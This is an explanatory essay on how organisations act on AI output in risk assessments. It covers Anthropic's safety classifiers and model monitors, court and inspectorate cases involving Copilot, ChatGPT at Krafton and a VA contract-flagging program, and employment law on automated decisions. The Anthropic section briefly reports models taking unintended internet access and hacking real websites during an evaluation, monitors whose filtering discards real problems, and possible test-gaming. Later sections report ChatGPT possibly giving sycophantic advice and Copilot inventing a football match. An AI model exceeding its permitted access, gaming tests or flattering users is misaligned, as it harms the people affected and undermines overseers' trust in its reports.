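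Anthropic also described regular tests in which it sent identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests could pass even if the classifiers were off somewhere else. Anthropic wrote in the report that if the classifiers stopped working and let harmful answers through, that would be worse than a period in which attackers had a reliable way around them, but it expected such failures to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months.

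The error therefore seems to have been an unchecked assumption that Anthropic knew every place where people could access its models. The published accounts don't attribute it to a false claim from a model. The classifiers are also models, but they can't misclassify traffic that never reaches them.

Logging was off on these platforms, so the lack of recorded misuse was no evidence of safety. An absence of alerts should reduce concern only if misuse would have made alerts more likely, and with logging off there are no alerts either way. A security team that finds no suspicious downloads by an employee should likewise check that the system was recording downloads at the time.

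The same gap could exist elsewhere. Zvi reports that Anthropic worried mainly that the mistake was a sign of others like it, and he agrees that this is the right concern.

### When Claude provides the evidence

After the February error, which a model didn't cause, Anthropic relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harm. It had the model screen every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Anthropic had little alternative, because reading 133 million exchanges at one minute each would take a person about 1,100 years of full-time work.

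Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Constantin gives their origins:

| Source | Flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers as a test | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

The small number of unexplained transcripts is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little. Anthropic could test this with the red-teaming exercises, where it knows people were trying to get dangerous answers, by measuring what share of those conversations Sonnet 5 flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges wouldn't be enough. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were harmful, but 0.1% of 133 million is 133,000.

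The red-teaming label also needs checking. Constantin reports a footnote in which Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's transcripts would look much like everyone else's. Telling them apart would require comparing each person's requests with the tasks their employer assigned.

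Anthropic also uses models as reviewers when it assesses misalignment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 monitor samples of how staff use Claude inside the company, and Opus 4.8 reviews proposed code changes. According to Zvi, a second filtering stage reduces the monitors' false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the evaluations it also discards most of the real problems. People then read around 50 cases a week. If nearly all the first-stage alerts are false, the filter lets them cover about 9,250 alerts a week instead of 50. The Tumbler Ridge case involved the same trade-off, but Anthropic can measure what its monitors miss by testing them on known examples.

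Known examples cover only the failures someone has thought of. Zvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of its evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model can usefully criticise an argument, and Zvi notes that Claude raised one of his own concerns, that Anthropic may have shaped its models to do well on the tests it uses to assess them. But the reviewing model belongs to the same family as the monitors and the systems under assessment, so it may share their blind spots.

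*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of part of the report, written for METR. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. With only this access, reviewers can find a weak argument, but they can't easily find a platform that the report leaves out. To discover the missing classifiers, someone would have had to send a test question from a contractor's account and see whether Claude answered it.

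## Cases examined by courts, inspectors and reporters

METR's reviewers worked only from what Anthropic had written. But a court can order a company to hand over its messages, and police inspectors can question the officers who prepared an assessment. In this way, outsiders have learned how model output influenced decisions at a South Korean games company and a British police force. In a third case, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a source gave reporters the code. None of the three is an AI company, but AI companies rarely disclose how they get from a model's output to a decision.

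### A match that never took place

Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, with no tickets for Maccabi's fans. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised Aston Villa to exclude them.

On 5 September, an intelligence manager at the force used Microsoft's Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK. The silver commander, the officer planning the operation, received the results by email the same day, according to a letter from the force that UK Parliament has published. On 24 October, the silver commander told the advisory group in a written report that Maccabi had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

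Officers had seven weeks to catch the error. According to JOE, Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that an officer had searched the system football officers use for match reports and found nothing relevant. If Maccabi had played in England two years earlier, that system would probably have contained a report, so the empty search may have been a clue that Copilot's answer was wrong.

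The written report also bypassed the people who should have checked it. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of police found that some of the material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit (Cooke, 2026). The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group didn't catch the error either. It accepted the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, according to the MPs' report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026).

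By then Copilot's answer appeared as an ordinary sentence in a police document. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers didn't know about it at first. Those officers therefore had no reason to suspect that sentence more than the others.

### Three explanations for one sentence

Guildford gave MPs three accounts of where the match had come from. On 1 December 2025 he blamed "some social media scraping", as The JC reports, and denied that the force had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said "We do not use AI" and attributed the error to a Google search. When the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. He then corrected this in a letter, quoted by Sky Sports, in which he wrote that the "erroneous result" came from Copilot.

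The Google explanation had some basis. According to the force's letter, its football officer had run a Google search and the manager had run a Copilot search, so somebody may have confused the two. The committee accepted that Guildford hadn't known about Copilot on 6 January and hadn't meant to mislead MPs. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised him for not finding out after MPs asked him directly about AI in December.

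The force took more than four months after the Copilot search to tell MPs correctly where one sentence came from, even with a parliamentary committee and an inspectorate asking. An employee who wanted to know where a claim in their personnel file came from would have much less power to get an answer.

Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the police watchdog is investigating Guildford and three others for gross misconduct, and that the force has banned the use of AI in similar intelligence work.

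### Seven more errors

The invented match received most of the attention, but Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the written report. These were about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, where there was serious disorder.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli army | Police had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
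| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
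| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

At least one of these errors may have started with a misunderstanding between people. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The British officer on the call later threw away his handwritten notes, so the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what he had heard.

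Copilot may have contributed to some of the others. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, though it doesn't specify which ones. It says the police also sent the advisory group AI-generated material in a letter of 10 October. The group first advised excluding the fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the report with the invented match, so the West Ham error can't explain its original advice. However, other output from Copilot may have influenced that advice.

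All seven errors make the disorder or the Maccabi fans look worse. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. Several errors could share a source, so the true odds are less extreme. The pattern still fits Cooke's conclusion that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had affected the assessment. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

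An accurate report might still have led to a ban. The committee agreed that the match was high-risk, and police had intelligence that some local people were urging others to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans. But before excluding the fans, the police might have considered measures suited to a threat against them rather than from them, such as escorting them or keeping them apart from everyone else.

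### A chief executive who wanted to avoid a payment

A model's output can also contribute to a bad decision even when it contains no invented facts. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It agreed to pay the sellers another $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a limit of $250 million, which would be reached at revenue of about $150 million. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of its operations unless Krafton had cause to dismiss them.

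In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would lead to a payment of about $192 million. The events that followed became the subject of a lawsuit, and the judge described them in detail in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026).

Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, already believed the company had paid too much, and he worried that the extra payment would make him look like a "pushover". On 20 May he asked Cleveland whether there was any need to rush the game's release. By the end of the month he had brought in Krafton's legal department and was considering his options.

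Kim's colleagues gave him conflicting advice. Maria Park, who handled corporate development, told him that the game wasn't in such bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the money and could face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Richard Yoon, the head of strategy, encouraged him to go further, writing on 27 June, when talks with the studio had stalled, that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied to Yoon, "Set a date."

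ChatGPT entered the story after Park's warning of 2 June. Its answer was much like hers. It told Kim that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", and he complained to Park about the contract. Kim went on using it, and at its suggestion he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio. He then asked what to do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT produced a strategy, and Will found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month:

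| ChatGPT's suggestion | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as being about quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites, falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down the right to publish on Steam, an online games shop | Took control of the studio's Steam access, so it couldn't release the game |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a legal letter and collected evidence about Cleveland's film projects |

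The summary of the strategy in Will's court opinion includes plans for replacing staff who left, but no suggestion to dismiss the three leaders. Krafton dismissed the leaders on 1 July, four days after Kim's exchange with Yoon.

Kim therefore already wanted to avoid the payment, and ChatGPT told him the main obstacle before giving him a detailed plan. Its output may have moved from an unwelcome answer to a helpful one because of sycophancy, or because Kim's question changed from what the contract allowed to what he should do if negotiations failed. His prompts might have settled this, but he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. ChatGPT's answer in that chat is known only because Kim repeated it to Park in a Slack message.

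### What the court held

Krafton told the three leaders it was dismissing them because they intended to release the game too early. During the lawsuit, it dropped that reason and argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly stopped doing their jobs and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

Will rejected both in March 2026. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for months without objecting. The downloads were wrong, but they weren't the intentional dishonesty that the contract required for a dismissal. Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and restore his access to Steam, and extended the deadline for the extra payment by 258 days. The founders didn't get their jobs back, because they had already handed day-to-day control to Gill.

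Krafton broke the contract by taking control and dismissing the leaders without cause. That would have been a breach whether the plan came from ChatGPT or a consultant, so the court didn't rule on the quality of ChatGPT's advice. There will be no further ruling because the two sides settled in July 2026, on terms that Krafton didn't disclose (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*).

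The downloads are relevant to leak investigations. Gill's late-night export on 2 June triggered an automatic security alert. When a colleague asked about it, he said he was "just backing a few things up", an answer Will considered incomplete. McGuire later downloaded 99,902 files and Cleveland 72,140. A model given only these logs could reasonably have rated all three as serious insider risks. Will instead found that they had feared Krafton would lock them out and were trying to protect the studio's work. They kept the files confidential and returned them when asked. The logs were accurate, but the reason for the downloads became clear only from testimony and Krafton's conduct at the time.

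### Two thousand contracts marked for cancellation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined the VA's review on 17 March. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk then ran. By his second day he had written a program that used OpenAI models to mark contracts he considered unnecessary as "MUNCHABLE".

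ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the program's code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts. The program prompted a model to extract details, such as the contract number and total value, from the first 10,000 characters of a contract. It then prompted a model to assess, from the same text, whether the VA could do without the contract.

In the first step, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts suggests several reasons. The program sometimes supplied an outdated version of a contract, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. The prompt for this simple task also included irrelevant instructions about what to cancel, which experts said can cause a model to make mistakes. Correct values were already available in public databases such as USAspending.

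In the second step, cutting the documents short did more damage, because the opening pages often didn't explain what a service was for. In one case the model labelled every field "not found" and still marked the contract for cancellation, on the grounds that nothing showed it involved essential care. The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and described the lifts as "critical safety devices".

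The instructions were also vague. They exempted "direct patient care" but didn't specify which other services a hospital needs in order to provide it. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that the service was several layers removed from patients and the VA could probably provide it itself. It flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly do the work, though Lavingia acknowledged the VA had a hiring freeze.

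Corrections to the prompt made matters worse. According to ProPublica, the only corrections that addressed past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set probably followed a colleague's complaint that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If people correct a program only when it fails to flag something, it will tend to flag more and more, whether or not its judgments improve.

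### What officials said about the contract reviews

Lavingia acknowledged that the code was flawed and said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". He blamed a lack of time and the older models available at the VA. He also said that VA staff had later corrected the contract values and that no contract had ended without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times.

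ProPublica couldn't confirm how thorough these checks were. Employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, staff had no more than 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to do it. A later ProPublica article quotes Scott Amey, a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, who doubted that the VA had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful.

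Ten people could have carefully reviewed all 2,000 flagged contracts in two and a half weeks if each contract took half an hour.

It's also unclear how much the list affected the VA's decisions. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its roughly 76,000 contracts. If it had chosen 600 at random, about 16 of them would have been on a list of 2,000. Two dozen is a minimum, so the real overlap may be far larger than chance would produce. But staff looking for the same kinds of savings would have chosen some of the same contracts without the list. Showing that the program caused a cancellation would require a record of who proposed it and what they had read.

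### What one original record would have caught

In each case, somebody could have checked the model's output against an original record. This would have corrected some of the errors, but not necessarily changed the decisions.

At West Midlands Police, anyone who checked either club's list of past matches would have found the West Ham error in a minute or two. Checking the official Dutch reports would have corrected at least four of the other seven errors, including the claim that Maccabi fans had thrown people into the river. The force already had those reports and had used them in its planning, but somebody also had to compare them with the new report sentence by sentence. That person should probably not have already favoured the ban.

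At Krafton, the original record was the purchase contract. Moments after Kim complained about ChatGPT's answer, Park sent him the clause on the leaders' control of the studio, which let them decide when to release games. Checking the answer against the contract would have confirmed that the payment was hard to avoid. Comparing ChatGPT's later plan with the clause would have been more useful, because the plan involved taking away the leaders' means of releasing games. But someone would still have had to stop Kim. A more accurate memo wouldn't have done so, because he had read the clause and Park had already warned him about a lawsuit.

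At the VA, looking up a contract in USAspending would have corrected its value, and a program could have looked up all of them. Checking a small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. Even if only one value in ten had been wrong, a random sample of 20 contracts would have had an 88% chance of including at least one error. Someone could also have sorted the list by value and seen that $34 million appeared more than a thousand times.

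Correct values wouldn't have kept the ceiling lifts from being flagged, however. Somebody had to read the rest of the contract. Even the full contract wouldn't have helped with the internet service, because the model had correctly identified what the VA was buying. The mistake was in the instruction to treat everything outside direct patient care as expendable. A nurse or a hospital manager could have pointed this out before the program ran, and one correction to the instructions could have prevented many wrong flags.

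### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These cases became public because something went wrong and somebody with enough power or information objected. The Home Affairs Committee doesn't normally examine individual police operations, but it made an exception because the ban had become a national controversy, which the prime minister had joined. Without the controversy, the invented match would probably have stayed in the file.

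The Krafton record exists because the sellers had up to $250 million at stake and could afford a trial. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, warns executives that their prompts may become evidence and may not be privileged if they don't involve legal advice from a lawyer. Some executives may respond by asking lawyers to check a model's advice, and others by keeping fewer records. In the VA case, reporters got the code from a source, and Lavingia had also published a version of it.

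Nobody holds an inquiry when a model's output is correct, so the three public failures are almost no use for estimating how often such assessments fail. At an invented rate of 1% of serious failures becoming public, three known cases would suggest about 300 failures. Nobody knows how many assessments of this kind organisations have made, and the failure rate would be 30% if they had made 1,000 but 0.3% if they had made 100,000.

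Collecting more failures doesn't solve this. The AI Incident Database lists the VA program as *Incident 1103*, one of many reported incidents. Such a collection can help people recognise a kind of error they haven't met before. But its size depends on how many people use AI and how many journalists are looking for mistakes, so a rise in entries doesn't mean models have become less reliable.

The selection also favours failures that the people affected know about. A ban on a club's supporters affects many people at once, and they all know about it. An employee who loses a promotion because a model's summary described them as a possible leaker may never learn that the summary exists. Mistakes like this are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the public record.

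To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose assessments without knowing how they had turned out. For example, an inspector could take 100 risk assessments at random from a police force or a company and trace every claim to its source. If five contained a false claim from a model, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but the estimate would cover assessments that nobody had complained about.

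## What the law requires and how an assessment can be checked

An inspector can trace the claims in an old assessment only if someone kept the records. European law will require employers to keep some of these records starting in December 2027. In the United States, an employer's duties depend largely on the state and on whether the decision affects union activity. None of the laws described here requires a company to confirm each claim in a model's memo before acting on the memo.

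### The EU's employment rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), signed on 8 July, delayed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The employment rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

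The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what an employer will then have to do. It must assign oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A worker who first learns after eight months that a model flagged her as a likely leaker may therefore find that the employer has deleted the log.

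Workers will also get a right to a clear explanation of the system's part in a decision that seriously affects them, according to *Deployer obligations* from the Austrian regulator RTR. This right doesn't entitle them to have the decision reversed. The Act's accuracy requirement is also limited because it applies to the system as a whole, so a system with a good overall record could meet it and still be wrong about an individual worker.

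The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies outside the EU, including American ones, when a system's output is used inside it. The rules would probably cover an assessment that a security team in San Francisco writes about an employee in Dublin.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the Act's categories and cover several of the situations discussed here. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

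A manager's signature doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the draft counts a system as making decisions if a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on its output. The draft also lists employee risk profiling and engagement with trade unions among the behaviours a monitoring system might assess.

A leak search is harder to classify. The draft excludes systems that an employer uses purely and exclusively to protect property and company assets. A security team could argue that this exclusion covers its search tool, while an employee the tool identifies could argue that it profiles workers for risk. The word "exclusively" supports the employee's argument if the company uses the results to discipline people, but the draft doesn't discuss leak searches.

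The European Commission's *Employment* gives some easier examples of high-risk and exempt systems. A background check that labels job applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk" is high-risk, even though a person reviews the files. A program that only compiles attendance records for managers is exempt. So is a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have finished them, provided it doesn't change the content. That last exemption assumes the assistant makes no mistakes. Claude changed the author and title of a citation in Anthropic's court filing when it was only formatting it, so it matters that managers in the Commission's example have to check the polished version.

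Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An investigator in the EU therefore can't use such a system to judge whether a suspected leaker sounds nervous in an interview.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers far more than high-risk systems. It requires personal data to be accurate and lets people see the data held about them and have errors corrected. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. An employee can therefore normally ask to see a model's sentence calling her a likely leaker, though national law can restrict this during an investigation.

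Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the worker can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, which almost any company could use by having someone approve a model's recommendation. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain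 the decision properly, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would have said it hadn't made a decision.

The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another. Its reasoning may also apply to a manager who relies on a model inside the same company, but the court didn't decide whether it does. A worker would need evidence of how much weight the manager gave to the output. A record showing that managers accepted 98 of a model's 100 recommendations would help somewhat.

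Article 22 may soon change. The Commission proposed rewording it in 2025 as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the revision (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament come next. The existing text applies until those negotiations end.

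### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules. Regulations under its employment discrimination law have covered automated-decision systems since October 2025. They apply to software that makes a decision about a worker or helps a person make one, so they can cover a chatbot's advice. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. But the regulations prohibit discrimination rather than error, so an employer might not break them by using a model that randomly flags people as leakers, without regard to race, sex or any other protected characteristic.

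The state's privacy regulations add duties from 1 January 2027 for larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. They would therefore not apply to a decision made by a manager who reads a model's memo and then looks at the access log.

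Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, required more. Employers would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and tell people before using AI as a substantial factor in an important decision. After an unfavourable decision, they would have to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to rewrite the Act continued. These duties may no longer be in force, so employers should check the current text.

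### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's hiring lawsuit has gone further than any other American case in testing who is responsible for a model's recommendation. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that nobody read his application, but it doesn't show what the software's answer was based on.

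Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

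Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, but under both, a vendor may still be responsible even if it calls its output advice. The SCHUFA case reached a similar conclusion. Both disputes concern vendors that affect very large numbers of people. A company that uses a tool it built on 30 employees is much less likely to face such a case, partly because 30 people are too few for a convincing statistical comparison.

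### Union activity

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers in the United States when they organise, strike or discuss their pay, whether or not they have a union. It excludes managers and supervisors. Employers may not spy on union activity or give workers the impression that they are. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, issued a memo proposing a stricter approach to electronic monitoring, but her successor withdrew it in February 2025.

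The Act doesn't mention models, but *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964) is relevant to mistaken assessments. The employer in that case dismissed two men who were organising a union because it believed a false report that they had threatened to use dynamite. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were illegal because an honest mistake about misconduct during protected activity is no defence. If a model's output wrongly indicates that a guard threatened violence during a strike campaign, an employer that dismisses the guard can break the law even if it sincerely believed the output.

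The table compares the rules for an employer that uses a model's output in a decision about a worker.

| Rule | Accuracy | Notice | Human review | Records | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Of the system overall | Yes | Oversight of the system | Logs for six months | Explanation only |
| GDPR | Of personal data | Yes | For some solely automated decisions | Enough to show compliance | For the same decisions |
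| California discrimination rules | No | No | No | Four years | No internal appeal |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Right to correct data | Yes | Sometimes, in place of an opt-out | Risk assessments | Sometimes |
| Colorado's 2024 Act, as passed | Right to correct data | Yes | On appeal, where feasible | Impact assessments | Yes |
| National Labor Relations Act | Some mistakes are no defence | No | No | No | Complaint to the Board, usually within six months |

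### What the rules miss

These rules fit a company that buys a system, gives it a defined job and records what it does. Several of the assessments described earlier don't follow that pattern.

Suppose a manager asks a general chatbot whether an employee seems disloyal. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intended. Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot marketed for every kind of task can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude such uses, and one line in the terms of service isn't enough. If the provider does exclude them properly, an employer that repurposes the chatbot may take on the provider's heavier duties, though it is unclear whether a single question would trigger this. In practice, the question may go unnoticed. The six-month rule covers only logs under the employer's control, not a chat in the manager's personal account.

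The AI Act's employment category covers people in a working relationship, so it doesn't reach a security team's threat file on protesters. California's new privacy duties apply to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, not to reporting a stranger to the police. The GDPR covers files about people in the EU more broadly, but it allows national laws to limit access when disclosure would harm an investigation. An American protester would often have no right to learn that a model had made a claim about her, let alone to correct it.

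A contractor's strike forecast can fall outside all the AI rules. Allied Universal's warning to Anthropic concerned a group of guards rather than a named person, and nobody has reported that a model produced it. Even when software does make the forecast, it is uncertain whether the rules apply. Asaithambi (2026) argues in *Decision Support or High-Risk?* that the AI Act's employment category is ambiguous about platforms that turn public labour-market information into advice for employers. A wrong forecast can still hurt workers, for instance if a customer responds by cancelling the guards' shifts.

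### Checking the strike memo

A company can fill these gaps with its own procedure. The memo from the beginning read, "Walkout this week, 80% likely; guards have voted to strike." The manager first splits this into single claims, including the unstated one that the vote covers this building. The manager then looks for an original record of each claim, which takes two phone calls in this invented example.

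| Claim | Where the manager checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The union held a strike vote | The union's office | Confirmed |
| The guards authorised a strike | The union's office | Confirmed, but it won't release the tally |
| The vote covers this building | The union and the contractor's list of sites | Confirmed by both |
| A walkout this week is 80% likely | No record can exist yet | The union has set no date |

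The manager should call the union's office instead of questioning the guard at the front desk. Asking a guard how she voted may make her feel threatened, and it can be illegal. For the same reason, the manager shouldn't ask a model to search the guards' social media posts for likely strikers.

The next step is to look for evidence against the memo's claim. The manager could ask whether the two sides have another bargaining session this week, whether the current contract forbids strikes until it expires, and how much notice the union usually gives. A model can suggest such questions, but its answers would need the same checks as the memo.

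The union says it has set no date, which changes the estimate considerably. Suppose the vote justifies raising the chance of an eventual strike from the base rate of 28% to 50%. If the strike is equally likely to start in any of the next five weeks, the chance that it starts this week is 10%. On the earlier figures, sending staff home was worthwhile above 20% and hiring replacement guards above 60%, so neither is worthwhile now, although both would have been at the memo's 80%.

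The manager then logs the forecast in words that someone else could score: "At least half of the guards scheduled at this building will miss a shift because of the dispute before midnight on Sunday." The entry includes the date, the model's version and prompt, and the two probabilities, 80% from the model and 10% from the manager. If the forecast event doesn't happen, the model's Brier score is 0.64 and the manager's is 0.01; if it does, the scores are 0.04 and 0.81. Fifty such entries would make a useful record of how accurate each has been.

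The company's next step should match what the manager has confirmed. A confirmed vote with no date is a good reason to get a quote for replacement guards and ask the union to announce any walkout in advance. In San Francisco the union announced its walkout three days ahead, which is enough time to tell people to work from home. Waiting therefore does the company little harm, unless some guards walk out without the union's approval.

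### Checking a claim about a suspected leaker

Suppose a reporter publishes the planned price of a new product, and a model writes: "The engineer probably sent the pricing plan. She opened it at 11:40 p.m. and has criticised the launch." The same steps apply, but a mistake would harm her much more than a needless day at home would harm office staff.

The memo makes three claims. The access log can establish whether she opened the plan and when. Logs often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 11:40 p.m. UTC is 4:40 p.m. in San Francisco in summer, so the visit that seemed suspiciously late may have happened in the afternoon. Her messages can show whether she criticised the launch, but criticism is weak evidence of leaking, and the law protects some complaints about working conditions. No record yet supports the third claim, that she sent anything.

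Investigators can use the article itself to narrow the list of suspects. Suppose 40 people opened the plan, but only 25 of them opened the one version containing the published price. If the leaker is one of those 25, the engineer's chance of being the leaker is 4% before any other evidence. To reach the 80% threshold used earlier for dismissal, her odds would have to rise from 1:24 to 4:1, which would take evidence about 96 times as likely if she is the leaker as if she isn't. A message to the reporter with the file attached might be that strong, but an afternoon visit to a file she uses for work is far too weak.

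To look for evidence that she was not the source, the investigators should run the same searches on the other 24 people. If nine of them also criticised the launch, her criticism is weak evidence against her. The investigators should also check whether anyone outside the company, such as a supplier, knew the price, and assign one person to argue that someone else was the source. A printer record or a colleague's calendar would add more evidence than having a second model analyse the same log.

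The investigators should then give her the log entries and the model's text about her a few days before meeting with her, so that she has a fair chance to answer them. She may know something that isn't in any file, such as that a colleague asked her to print the plan for a meeting. The investigators have to check her explanation too, because it is as unverified as the model's accusation. Someone who didn't run the investigation and has the authority to reject its conclusion should make the decision.

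In the EU, she could normally use the GDPR to obtain much of this material. In the United States, most private employers can dismiss people without showing them any evidence. American workers with a union can ask for a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline, but this doesn't give them access to the log. Most American employees have a right to answer only if company policy grants it.

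### Cost, speed and secrecy

Checking takes time, so the amount should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If checking the case against the engineer costs $2,000 in staff time and a wrongful dismissal would do $200,000 of harm to her and the company, the check is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than one percentage point. A claim that affects only which meeting room to book doesn't need checking.

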